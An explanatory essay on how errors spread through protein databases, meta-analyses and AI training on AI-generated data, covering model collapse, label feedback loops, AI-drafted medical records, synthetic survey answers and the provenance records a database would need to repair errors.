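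In the bracket, x is inherited error and the rest is new error. If the software copies only from tested records and the tests are right, x drops out and the probability is (1 − q)ε. The table starts from a database of correct, tested records, with q = 0.01 and ε = 0.05.

| Growth of the database | Share wrong, copying from any record | Share wrong, copying only from tested records |
|---|---|---|
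| 10 times | 11% | 4% |
| 100 times | 20% | 5% |
| 1,000 times | 28% | 5% |

The error rate of a single copy is the same in both columns. Copying only from tested records would leave many proteins blank, because they don't closely resemble any tested protein. These percentages are only an illustration, since real software picks similar records instead of random ones and curators fix some mistakes.

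In the classic study *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (2009), Schnoes, Brown and colleagues used data from 2005 to check 7,255 sequences assigned to 37 well-studied families of enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions). They tested whether each sequence had the features that its annotated function requires. In Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that experts review, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In three databases that relied mainly on software, average error rates for groups of related families ranged from a few percent to more than 60 percent. About 85 percent of the errors they classified were annotations more specific than the evidence supported.

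The error rate also rose over time. Almost none of the sequences submitted for these families in 1993 had a wrong annotation, compared with about 40 percent of those submitted in 2005. Errors spreading from one record to another would produce such a rise, and Schnoes and colleagues found clusters of errors that looked copied. One protein was labeled "mandelate racemase" but closely resembled a different enzyme, and 11 very similar sequences had the same wrong label. They couldn't prove that anyone had copied it, because the records didn't show where the annotations came from. They had also chosen families whose members are easy to confuse, so the error rate across a whole database was probably lower.

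A spelling mistake gives clearer evidence of copying. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* (2015) found 99 protein entries with "Putaitve" instead of "Putative", a typo that many people are unlikely to have made independently. Curators corrected many of the early entries, but *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022) still found the misspelling in 83 records in GenBank, a public archive of genetic sequences, and 46 in its curated counterpart, RefSeq.

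### Protein names from a language model

In 2022, UniProt began using a language model to name proteins that its other software couldn't. The model, ProtNLM, generates an English name from a protein's amino acid sequence. EMBL-EBI's *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation* announced more than 40 million new annotations. By 2024, Bateman and colleagues counted just over 28 million. A later version of ProtNLM withdrew many names, and UniProt has also been limiting its number of records, which may explain the fall.

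UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022), an interview with ProtNLM developer Andreea Gane, explains that the team trained the model on names from both the reviewed and unreviewed parts of the database, after removing or standardizing unsuitable ones. Many of the training names had therefore been predicted by software.

*Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* (2025) reports that in the developers' own evaluation, ProtNLM gave exactly the name in the database for 57 percent of the test proteins. Experts examined a sample of the rest, from which the team estimated that another 35 percent of the names were correct. They could neither confirm nor reject the remaining 8 percent.

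An exact match shows only that the model agrees with the database, which may be wrong. The test also used proteins that already had names, whereas UniProt uses ProtNLM for proteins that its other methods couldn't name. ProtNLM's errors may differ between these two groups, just as a model's labeling errors may differ between hospitals.

In a second test, closer to the real task, the developers predicted the three-dimensional structures of about 1,500 uncharacterized proteins that ProtNLM had named Cas9, the DNA-cutting protein used in gene editing. Among the 100 with the highest model scores, 68 percent had structures like Cas9's and 16 percent resembled related proteins. Those are good results for uncharacterized proteins, but about one in six of the model's most confident answers lacked this support.

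*Functional annotation of a divergent genome using sequence and structure-based similarity* (2024) compared ProtNLM's names for 3,080 predicted genes of *Vairimorpha necatrix*, a single-celled parasite of caterpillars, with an outside team's partly manual annotations. Up to 121 of ProtNLM's names, about 4 percent, looked wrong, including "Pine wood nematode protein" and "Flagellar FliJ protein". Half of the suspect names belonged to proteins of other parasites that live inside cells, and about a third of those scored above 0.2, UniProt's cutoff for using a name. The team thought these might reflect a real similarity and suggested adding "-like" to them. It also adopted 229 of ProtNLM's names for proteins it couldn't identify itself.

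This comparison may have missed some errors, because a wrong name that would suit the organism is much harder to spot than an obvious mismatch, such as a nematode's protein in a different parasite.

Some protein records contain errors before anyone names the protein. *Chimeric mis-annotations of genes remain pervasive in eukaryotic non-model organisms* (2025) found signs that some "uncharacterized" proteins are really two neighboring genes that software merged by mistake. Reviewed proteins that matched these records often covered only about half of the sequence. Even a perfect naming model couldn't give a merged record a single correct name, because the record combines two genes.

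UniProt marks where its annotations come from. The ProtNLM names are in the unreviewed part of the database, and users can list them all with one search. A reply in the forum thread *Where/how do proteins with "-like" in their names get their names?* explains that evidence labels distinguish expert-reviewed annotations from automatic ones and from those imported from other databases. In 2022, however, protein pages didn't show the model's score for a name, so users had to run a separate program to see it. Anyone who downloads only the names also doesn't get the evidence labels.

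### Predicted enzyme functions, checked one by one

The most detailed recent check of machine predictions had much worse results. An earlier study had used the model DeepECTransformer to predict the functions of 453 *E. coli* proteins whose functions were supposedly unknown. Each prediction was an EC number, a four-part code for the reaction an enzyme carries out. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues compared all 453 predictions with databases and published experiments.

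| Result of the check | Proteins |
|---|---|
| Correct, but already in UniProt | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than UniProt | 27 |
| Correct and new to UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Wrong: a function repeated across many proteins | 126 |
| Wrong: the function of a related protein | 42 |
| Wrong: contradicted by other evidence | 77 |

The evidence contradicted 245 of the predictions, or 54 percent. UniProt already had the identical EC number for 121 proteins, and 87 percent of those numbers were in the version of UniProt used to train the model. A correct answer for such proteins is weak evidence that the model can identify unknown ones.

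Many of the errors would be obvious to someone who looked beyond the single sequence. The model labeled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of signaling enzyme, but none of them resembled that family, and experiments had already shown that 8 did something else. It predicted that another protein makes mycothiol, a substance *E. coli* doesn't produce.

The team also measured which parts of a sequence influenced the model. Correct predictions depended on a few positions, often ones known to matter for the reaction, while wrong predictions depended on no position in particular. A database could use this difference to screen predictions before adding them.

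The original study tested three of its predictions in the laboratory, and all three proteins carried out the predicted reaction. After re-examining them, De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues upheld only one prediction, judging the second uncertain and the third wrong. The third protein, YciO, made the expected product about 20,000 times more slowly than the enzyme known to do that job, and experiments in living cells had shown that it couldn't replace that enzyme. A "tested in the laboratory" label would have made this annotation look reliable.

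The 54 percent figure applies to proteins that researchers had failed to identify for years, so it shouldn't be applied to machine predictions in general. The study didn't examine whether any database had adopted the wrong predictions, but it shows how many errors could enter if a database accepted such a list without checking it.

### Numbers and phrases taken from papers

Less is known about how errors spread from databases that models extract from scientific papers, but a single wrong value can have a large effect there. A *meta-analysis* combines the results of several studies, and the simplest kind gives each study a weight of

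1 / (standard error)²

Suppose five trials compare a blood pressure drug with a placebo, each with 100 patients per group. In four, the drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points, and in the fifth, by 6. The standard deviation, which measures how much patients differ from each other, is 10 in every group. The trials therefore have equal weight, and the combined effect is 2.8 points.

But the fifth paper reports the standard error of each group's average, which is 10/√100 = 1, and the model enters this 1 in the column for standard deviations. The fifth trial now appears ten times as precise as the others and gets 100 times the weight. The combined effect becomes

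(4 × 2 + 100 × 6) / 104 = 5.8 points

The table lists the correct effect for all five trials, but one standard deviation is wrongly entered as 1. That number does appear in the paper, so a check for invented values wouldn't catch the error. Comparing the trials would, because the other four standard deviations are 10. If other teams reuse the table, their meta-analyses will repeat the error and appear to confirm the larger effect.

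UniProt's curators have been testing language models for summarizing papers and drafting annotations. Bateman and colleagues write that pilot projects were measuring the models' precision and recall, but report no results.

Researchers can sometimes trace an error through the literature because its wording is nonsense. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025) traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which describes no real technique. It seems to have originated when software scanned papers from the 1950s and joined words from two neighboring columns. Decades later it turned up in papers by Iranian researchers, probably through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. By April 2025 it was in 22 papers, and language models such as GPT-4o could reproduce it.

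Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that Springer Nature retracted one paper containing the phrase, MDPI corrected another, and Elsevier at first defended the wording in a third. Elsevier later issued a correction. Software can now search millions of articles for the phrase, but it can't find a plausible wrong number this way.

### The case that databases can repair errors

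Defenders of automatic annotation point out that databases had many errors before language models were used. *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations* (Jones, Brown and Baumann, 2007) estimated that 49 percent of annotations were wrong where curators had relied on similar sequences, and 13 to 18 percent where they hadn't. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (2021) reported laboratory tests of 122 sequences from one enzyme class and inferred that at least 78 percent of the sequences in the class might have the wrong annotation. A model that is wrong a fifth of the time could therefore improve some parts of a database, especially if its predictions replace older guesses.

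Tracing a model's wrong prediction to its source can also reveal old mistakes in a database. In *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* (2005), a statistical model classified one protein differently from the database. The researchers found that the database was right about this protein but wrong about a similar one, and that the wrong record had led to the model's wrong prediction. After they corrected that record, the model classified the first protein correctly.

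The strongest argument for a central database is that one correction can fix many records. *UniProt: the Universal Protein Knowledgebase in 2023* describes 8,280 rules that assign annotations to unreviewed proteins. UniProt checks every unreviewed record against every rule at each release, so correcting a faulty rule can update all the annotations that depend on it. The later version of ProtNLM similarly changed many doubtful names back to "uncharacterized".

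This kind of repair works only where the database controls its annotations and knows how it produced them. GenBank is an archive, so only the people who submitted a record can correct its annotation. When Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked 111 wrong annotations, 96 percent hadn't changed. Even when someone fixes a record, the fix may not reach its copies. Goudey and colleagues examined 123 million bacterial records in GenBank and found structured information about the source of the annotation in 73 percent. Of those, 10 percent pointed to source records that no longer existed under that identifier. These annotations weren't necessarily wrong, since some sources had disappeared only because they were duplicates, but nobody could update them by following the link.

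Tracing copied records matters even when curators are fairly quick. Suppose software copies each wrong record once every two years on average, and a curator finds and fixes the original after five years. By then it has produced at least two or three copies. If the curator fixes only the original, the number of wrong records keeps growing. If the database can also trace the copies, it can correct them all at once, except in files that users have already downloaded.

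Reducing duplicates also helps. UniProt's *Upcoming changes in our selection of Reference Proteomes* (2025) describes a plan that, from the first release of 2026, would keep mainly the proteins of selected representative genomes, along with reviewed entries and some others with useful experimental data. Users should see fewer near-identical records that seem to confirm each other. But removing records can break links from other databases, unless the links point to an archive that keeps old versions.

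### What a database would have to record

Errors spread most easily when software copies from earlier predictions, the values look plausible, and nobody can trace the copies. To make repair possible, a database would need a *provenance record* for each value, showing where it came from and what has happened to it since.

| Information to keep | What users could do with it |
|---|---|
| Whether the value comes from an experiment, an expert or a prediction | Copy only from tested records |
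| The source record or passage, with its version | Count copies once and update them after a correction |
| The model, its version, the prompt and the date | Find every value that a faulty model produced |
| The model's confidence score | Set a stricter cutoff for their own study |
| Whether a person checked the value, what they found, and how likely it was to be selected for checking | Estimate the remaining error and correct for it |

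As the YciO case shows, an enzyme's activity in a test tube and its role in a living cell are different findings, so a record's description of the evidence should specify which one the experiment measured.

Annotation software often calculates confidence scores already, so storing them takes little extra work. Goudey and colleagues note that databases rarely do so, which leaves later users unable to account for the uncertainty that builds up each time an annotation is copied. The same database field could hold newer measures, such as the score Emory University (2026) describes for how well a protein language model has represented a particular protein. Emory reports that poor representations often failed to capture meaningful biology.

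The last row of the table would let users apply the corrections described earlier, such as design-based supervised learning, but the database would have to keep the model's original value next to the human one. If a curator overwrites a wrong value, the record becomes correct, but nobody can use the model's error to estimate the errors in unchecked records.

It would also have to choose some records at random for checking. Swiss-Prot can't serve as the validation sample for the rest of UniProt, however accurate it is, because its curators concentrate on the most studied proteins, while ProtNLM is used for the least studied.

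## Whether training on AI-generated data amplifies errors

A model trained on wrong values may average out scattered mistakes, repeat consistent ones, or add mistakes of its own that the next model then learns. This differs from software copying a wrong value from one database to another, which spreads the error but doesn't make it worse.

A model can train on AI-generated data in two ways. It can learn from text, images or measurements that an earlier model generated, as when a hospital trains a note-writing system on notes that AI drafted. It can also learn from real records that an earlier model labeled, as when a researcher trains a small, cheap classifier on a large model's adverse event labels.

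### How generated data lose rare cases

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the risk of training on generated text widely known. The researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it write a continuation of every passage. They then trained a fresh copy of OPT-125m on those continuations and repeated the process for several generations.

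The later models predicted real text less well. They mostly wrote passages to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, plus some that it would never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Shumailov and colleagues call this decline *model collapse*.

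Rare cases disappear first. Suppose 1 note in 1,000 mentions a particular side effect, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly generates 1,000 new notes. The chance that none of them mentions the side effect is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37 percent

If none does, a model trained only on the new notes can't learn that the side effect exists.

Numbers lose their spread in a similar way. Suppose a model learns the average and variance of n blood pressure readings, generates n new readings from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and passes them to the next model. Each estimate of the variance is correct on average, but the errors multiply. If one estimate is 10 percent too high and the next is 10 percent too low, the variance ends at 1.1 × 0.9, or 99 percent, of its original value. Shumailov and colleagues prove that it eventually shrinks to zero. After t generations, it is typically about

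original variance × e^(−t/(n − 1))

With 100 readings, 100 generations reduce the variance to about 36 percent of its original value. With 10,000 readings, 99 percent remains.

The average also drifts, because each generation inherits the sampling errors of the one before. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this drift, not the shrinking variance, causes the unlimited growth in error that the same theorem describes. They also calculate that complete collapse would be so slow for models trained on web-scale text that developers could train trillions of models before noticing it, although rare cases would disappear sooner.

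### Adding new data to the old

In these examples, each generation discards all the earlier data. When Shumailov and colleagues instead included a random 10 percent of the original data in each generation's training, performance declined only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that real training datasets grow over time because developers add new data to the old. They trained a series of small language models, starting with simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When each model's stories replaced the previous ones as training data for the next model, the models became worse at predicting the original stories. When the researchers added the new stories to the old, the models did as well as before or better. A model that generates molecular shapes showed much the same pattern. With a model that generates faces, keeping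 the old data only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses still disappeared.

They explain the difference with linear regression. Start with T records, d explanatory variables and random noise of variance σ² in the outcome. Fit a regression, use it to generate T new outcomes with fresh noise, and repeat. After n rounds of fitting, the expected squared error is

replacing the data: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

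adding to the data: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

If the data accumulate, batch i makes up only 1/i of the dataset when it arrives. Its noise therefore moves the estimate 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

Growing datasets are part of the reason, since more data reduce the noise. The middle column below shows the error when each generation trains on an equally large dataset generated entirely by the previous model. All figures are multiples of the first model's error.

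| Rounds of fitting | Replace the data | Replace with a growing dataset | Add to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

The growing synthetic dataset slows the increase in error, but the error stays bounded only if the original data are kept. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for other well-behaved statistical models, but shows that some models can collapse severely even when data accumulate.

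### Errors that don't average out

The regression result assumes that the only errors are random noise around the previous model's predictions. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, consider synthetic data that follow a slightly wrong rule. They train a regression on a mixture of real and synthetic records. When there are many more records than variables, its squared error is about

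σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is the total number of records, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic rule is from the true one. Collecting more data shrinks the first term but not the second, just as it leaves the bias in a plug-in analysis.

Dohmatob and colleagues warn that even 1 percent synthetic data can lead to collapse, by which they mean that the model stops improving as the dataset grows. Suppose there are 100 variables, and σ² and c² both equal 1. With 1 percent synthetic data, the second term is 0.0001, which matters little below about a million records. With 10 percent, it is 0.01, as large as the first term at 10,000 records.

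In the team's experiments, networks trained on handwritten digits stopped improving. GPT-2 models trained on children's stories improved more slowly when the data included synthetic stories, and the team expected them to level off eventually. Giving the synthetic data less weight doesn't solve the problem, because the best weight falls toward zero as the dataset grows.

### Filtering the data

Developers can also check synthetic data before training on them. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a model that learns from another model's labels after a *verifier*, which can be a person or a program, has removed some of them. Let p be the share of labels that are wrong, φ the share of correct labels that the verifier keeps, and ψ the share of wrong labels that it keeps. In an idealized case with unlimited data, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if

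p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

This condition means that most of the remaining labels are correct. Without a filter, all labels are kept (φ and ψ are both 1), so the condition holds only if fewer than half of them are wrong. A verifier that keeps 90 percent of the correct labels and 30 percent of the wrong ones raises that limit to 75 percent. Above the limit, the new model learns the opposite of the truth.

Models can't always choose their own best answers. In one test, a model calculated eigenvalues, which are properties of matrices. The answer it ranked highest was within 1 percent of the correct value only 19 percent of the time, but at least one of its 50 candidate answers was that close 60 percent of the time. A stronger model isn't always a better verifier, either. In another test, models trained on news summaries written by Llama 2 did worse when the newer Llama 3 selected the summaries than when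 Llama 2 did.

A verifier can also pass its own mistakes on to the model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows for linear regression that filtering can improve a model at first, but that repeated retraining pulls the estimates toward the verifier's "knowledge center". If a verifier rejects notes that mention unusual side effects, the model will gradually stop generating them, even though every note it trains on has passed a check.

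Filtering still often works well. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites evidence that a filtered subset of synthetic data can be much better for training than the unfiltered data, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset. When developers don't know which texts are synthetic, they can filter with a detector of AI-written text. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) studies this approach.

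### Where the dispute stands

Researchers disagree partly because they use "model collapse" to mean different things. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the leveling off showed that collapse had been avoided.

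Schaeffer and colleagues expect models trained on web data to avoid a catastrophic decline, since developers keep their old data and are getting better at filtering. They expect some rare data to be lost, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly. By contrast, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that recovery is then nearly impossible. The claim about recovery seems too strong when the original data survive, because developers can train a new model on them.

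The loss of rare cases is therefore the best-supported concern, and recent work has begun to study it separately. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) tries to forecast the probability that a model's coverage of a rare group will fall below a chosen level.

Keeping old data may protect scientific records less well than it protects web-trained models. A hospital that starts using AI to draft its notes still has its older notes, but those don't cover a drug introduced later, and all the notes about that drug may be AI drafts.

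### Learning from another model's labels

When models label real notes, the notes stay the same, but the labels can get worse with each generation of models. Suppose the two drugs again have true adverse event rates of 20 and 30 percent, and a model labels the notes with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 for both. A second model learns only from those labels, reproduces them, and adds independent errors at the same rates. A third model does the same with the second model's labels.

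| Labels | Older drug | New drug | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| First model | 20% | 27.5% | 7.5 |
| Second model | 20% | 25.6% | 5.6 |
| Third model | 20% | 24.2% | 4.2 |

Each generation shrinks the gap between the drugs' rates by a quarter. The older drug's rate stays at 20 percent because misses and false positives cancel there, and any other rate drifts toward that value. After three generations, an event with a true rate of 2 percent would appear to have a rate of about 12 percent. Repeated labeling can make a rare event look common, whereas repeated text generation tends to remove rare events from the text.

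Fresh human labels stop the decline. If a share f of each generation's training labels are new and correct, and the rest come from the previous model, the gap in the training data settles at

10f / [1 − 0.75(1 − f)]

The gap is 8 points if half the labels are correct and about 3 points if a tenth are. The model trained on these data adds its own errors, which shrink the gaps in its labels to 6 and 2.3 points.

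Keeping the original human labels without adding new ones only slows the decline. If each generation adds a batch of model labels as large as the original human-labeled batch, the gap in the combined data is 6.1 points with ten batches and 3.4 with a hundred. Errors in the model labels always shrink the gap, so they don't average out as the noise in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression does.

Real models may not compound errors like this. If the first model tends to miss events in long notes, the second can learn to miss them too. If each model copied the previous one's mistakes exactly, the gap would stay at 7.5 points instead of growing. If the first model's mistakes are random, the second may even be more accurate, because most of the labels on similar notes are correct.

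Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far label bias can grow. In each round, they add m records labeled by people and k labeled by the current model, then train a new model on all the data so far. Suppose a model's labels never differ from its training data by more than δ on the chosen measure of bias, and that δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows. The total distortion then stays below

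(m + k)/m × δ

In the two-drug example, one round of labeling changes the gap by at most 2.5 points. If people label half the new records, the distortion can't exceed 5 points. The actual distortion is 4 points, because the gap in the model's labels settles at 6 points.

The size of δ depends partly on how the model chooses a label. Suppose some photos of female health workers give no clue whether the person is a doctor or a nurse, and two-thirds of these photos are labeled "nurse" in the training data. A model that always gives the most probable label will label all of them "nurse", and the next model will learn from those labels. A model that labels a random two-thirds of them "nurse" will preserve the original share. Researchers usually choose the most probable label because it is more likely to be correct for any given record, but this also makes bias more likely to grow.

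Taori and Hashimoto tested whether retraining a model on its own labels amplifies bias, using photos of activities in which about 70 percent of the people were labeled female. The first model labeled 90 percent of them female. After 16 rounds of retraining, the figure was 95 percent when the model supplied half the new labels and 97 percent when it supplied 80 percent of them. Most of the distortion therefore came from the first model, and retraining on its labels added 5 to 7 points.

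Feedback did much less harm on a task with clearer answers. In a collection where half the pictures showed dogs, the share labeled as dogs rose by less than 1 percentage point over 90 rounds. Accuracy improved because the dataset was growing.

### AI-drafted medical records

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested what could happen if medical AI learned from AI-written records. In one experiment, a model wrote reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays. Each later generation of the model was trained on the same X-rays, paired only with the previous generation's reports.

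After four generations, the reports' vocabulary fell from 8,186 words to 94. The share of reports that stated "no acute findings" when the X-ray showed a serious problem rose from 13.3 to 40.3 percent. In a separate text-only experiment, the sampled fourth-generation reports never mentioned masses, nodules or fractures. Some of the paper's other figures conflict, including those for collapsed lungs.

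The team also tested remedies on GPT-2, using *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts real reports. After four generations without real data, perplexity was 211.5. When a quarter of the training data was real, it was only 8.2, close to the first model's score of about 5.4. But the model's own reports used only 43 different words, compared with 62 when there were no real data. Filtering raised the number to 93. A model can therefore recover most of its ability to predict real text while its own reports remain repetitive.

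Generating five times as much synthetic data by the last generation made perplexity worse, at 346.6.

These experiments are closed loops, in which no new human-written reports enter after the start and nobody corrects the AI's drafts before the next model trains on them. He et al. acknowledge that contamination in real hospitals may be more gradual, but they cite figures showing that 31.5 percent of US hospitals had already introduced generative AI into clinical work.

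The corrections described earlier also wouldn't fix errors in AI-drafted notes. Suppose the older drug's notes are complete, but the AI that drafts the new drug's notes leaves out a fifth of the adverse events. The recorded rates would be 20 and 24 percent, so the true 10-point gap would shrink to 4 points. People who read a random sample of the notes would find the same 4-point gap, because the notes don't contain the missing events. The researcher would have to check the notes against another source, such as laboratory results or interviews with patients.

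### AI-generated survey answers

Some researchers ask a language model to answer a survey as if it were a person of a certain age, sex and political background. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a review of papers on language models and surveys, 34 percent of which used this method.

AI-generated survey answers are sometimes realistic. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante and Verelst, 2025) compared 189,696 AI-generated profiles with a Chilean opinion survey and found accuracy above 90 percent on questions about trust, but results varied considerably between questions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reviews evidence that such answers can misrepresent how opinions vary across a population and within its subgroups.

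*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that AI-generated answers covered too narrow a range and were too consistent with one another. This can make effects look larger than they are. Suppose two groups of people differ by 3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, a standardized effect of 0.3. If the AI's answers show the same difference but have a standard deviation of only 6, the effect appears to be 0.5. A researcher who assumes an effect of 0.5 and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting it will recruit about 63 people per group. The actual chance of detecting the effect will be about 39 percent.

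AI-generated answers could also distort an evidence summary. Suppose four surveys of 1,000 people each find 40 percent support for a policy, and a fifth contains 20,000 AI-generated answers with 50 percent support. If a reviewer doesn't know the fifth survey's answers are AI-generated and weights the surveys by size, the combined estimate will be 48 percent.

*Plausible but Not Valid* describes a risk that later models will learn from AI-generated answers published as human data. Researchers might then fail to notice the bias, because the "human" answers they use for comparison would contain it too. The paper presents this as a possible consequence and doesn't measure it.

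### Generated measurements in biology

*Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology* (Burger, 2026) considers similar risks in large-scale studies of genes, proteins and other molecules, and distinguishes generated hypotheses from generated data. Researchers may waste time testing a useless drug candidate that a model suggests, but the experiment should reveal the mistake, whereas mistakes in measurements generated by the model become part of the evidence.

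In maps of gene activity in tissue, for example, models that fill in missing values can create false associations, so researchers need to independently confirm associations found this way (*From descriptive to generative*).

Burger thinks some generated data can be fairly safe, such as artificial measurements of healthy people used for comparison with patients. If invented values make the healthy group more varied, unusual patients will stand out less. Researchers may then miss real effects, but they shouldn't find many false ones.

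This argument assumes that generated data vary at least as much as real data, but model collapse makes them vary less. Suppose a researcher flags any measurement more than 1.96 standard deviations from the healthy average, expecting to flag 5 percent of healthy people. If she estimates the standard deviation from generated data and it is 30 percent too small, she will flag 17 percent of healthy people.

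In Öz's *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (2026), a news article about the paper, Burger says the usual problem is subtler than an invented result. AI may distort real measurements during processing, and a researcher who doesn't understand how the model works may not notice. Burger's argument doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Tracing the effect in real research

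The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" passed from published papers into language models, but AI doesn't seem to have created it, so it isn't evidence that AI-generated data made later models worse. The protein-naming model ProtNLM is a more relevant example because it was trained partly on software-predicted names, but its evaluations didn't show which of its mistakes came from incorrect names in its training data.

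Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers began watermarking their system's translations because they worried that the system would later train on its own output from the web.

Measuring the effect in medicine would require records that show which passages AI wrote. He et al. recommend permanent tags for this purpose. Researchers could then train one model on all the notes and another on only the human-written ones, using equal numbers of similar patients. They could test both models against diagnoses confirmed by other means. To measure the effect on a published finding, they could repeat its analysis with each model's labels.
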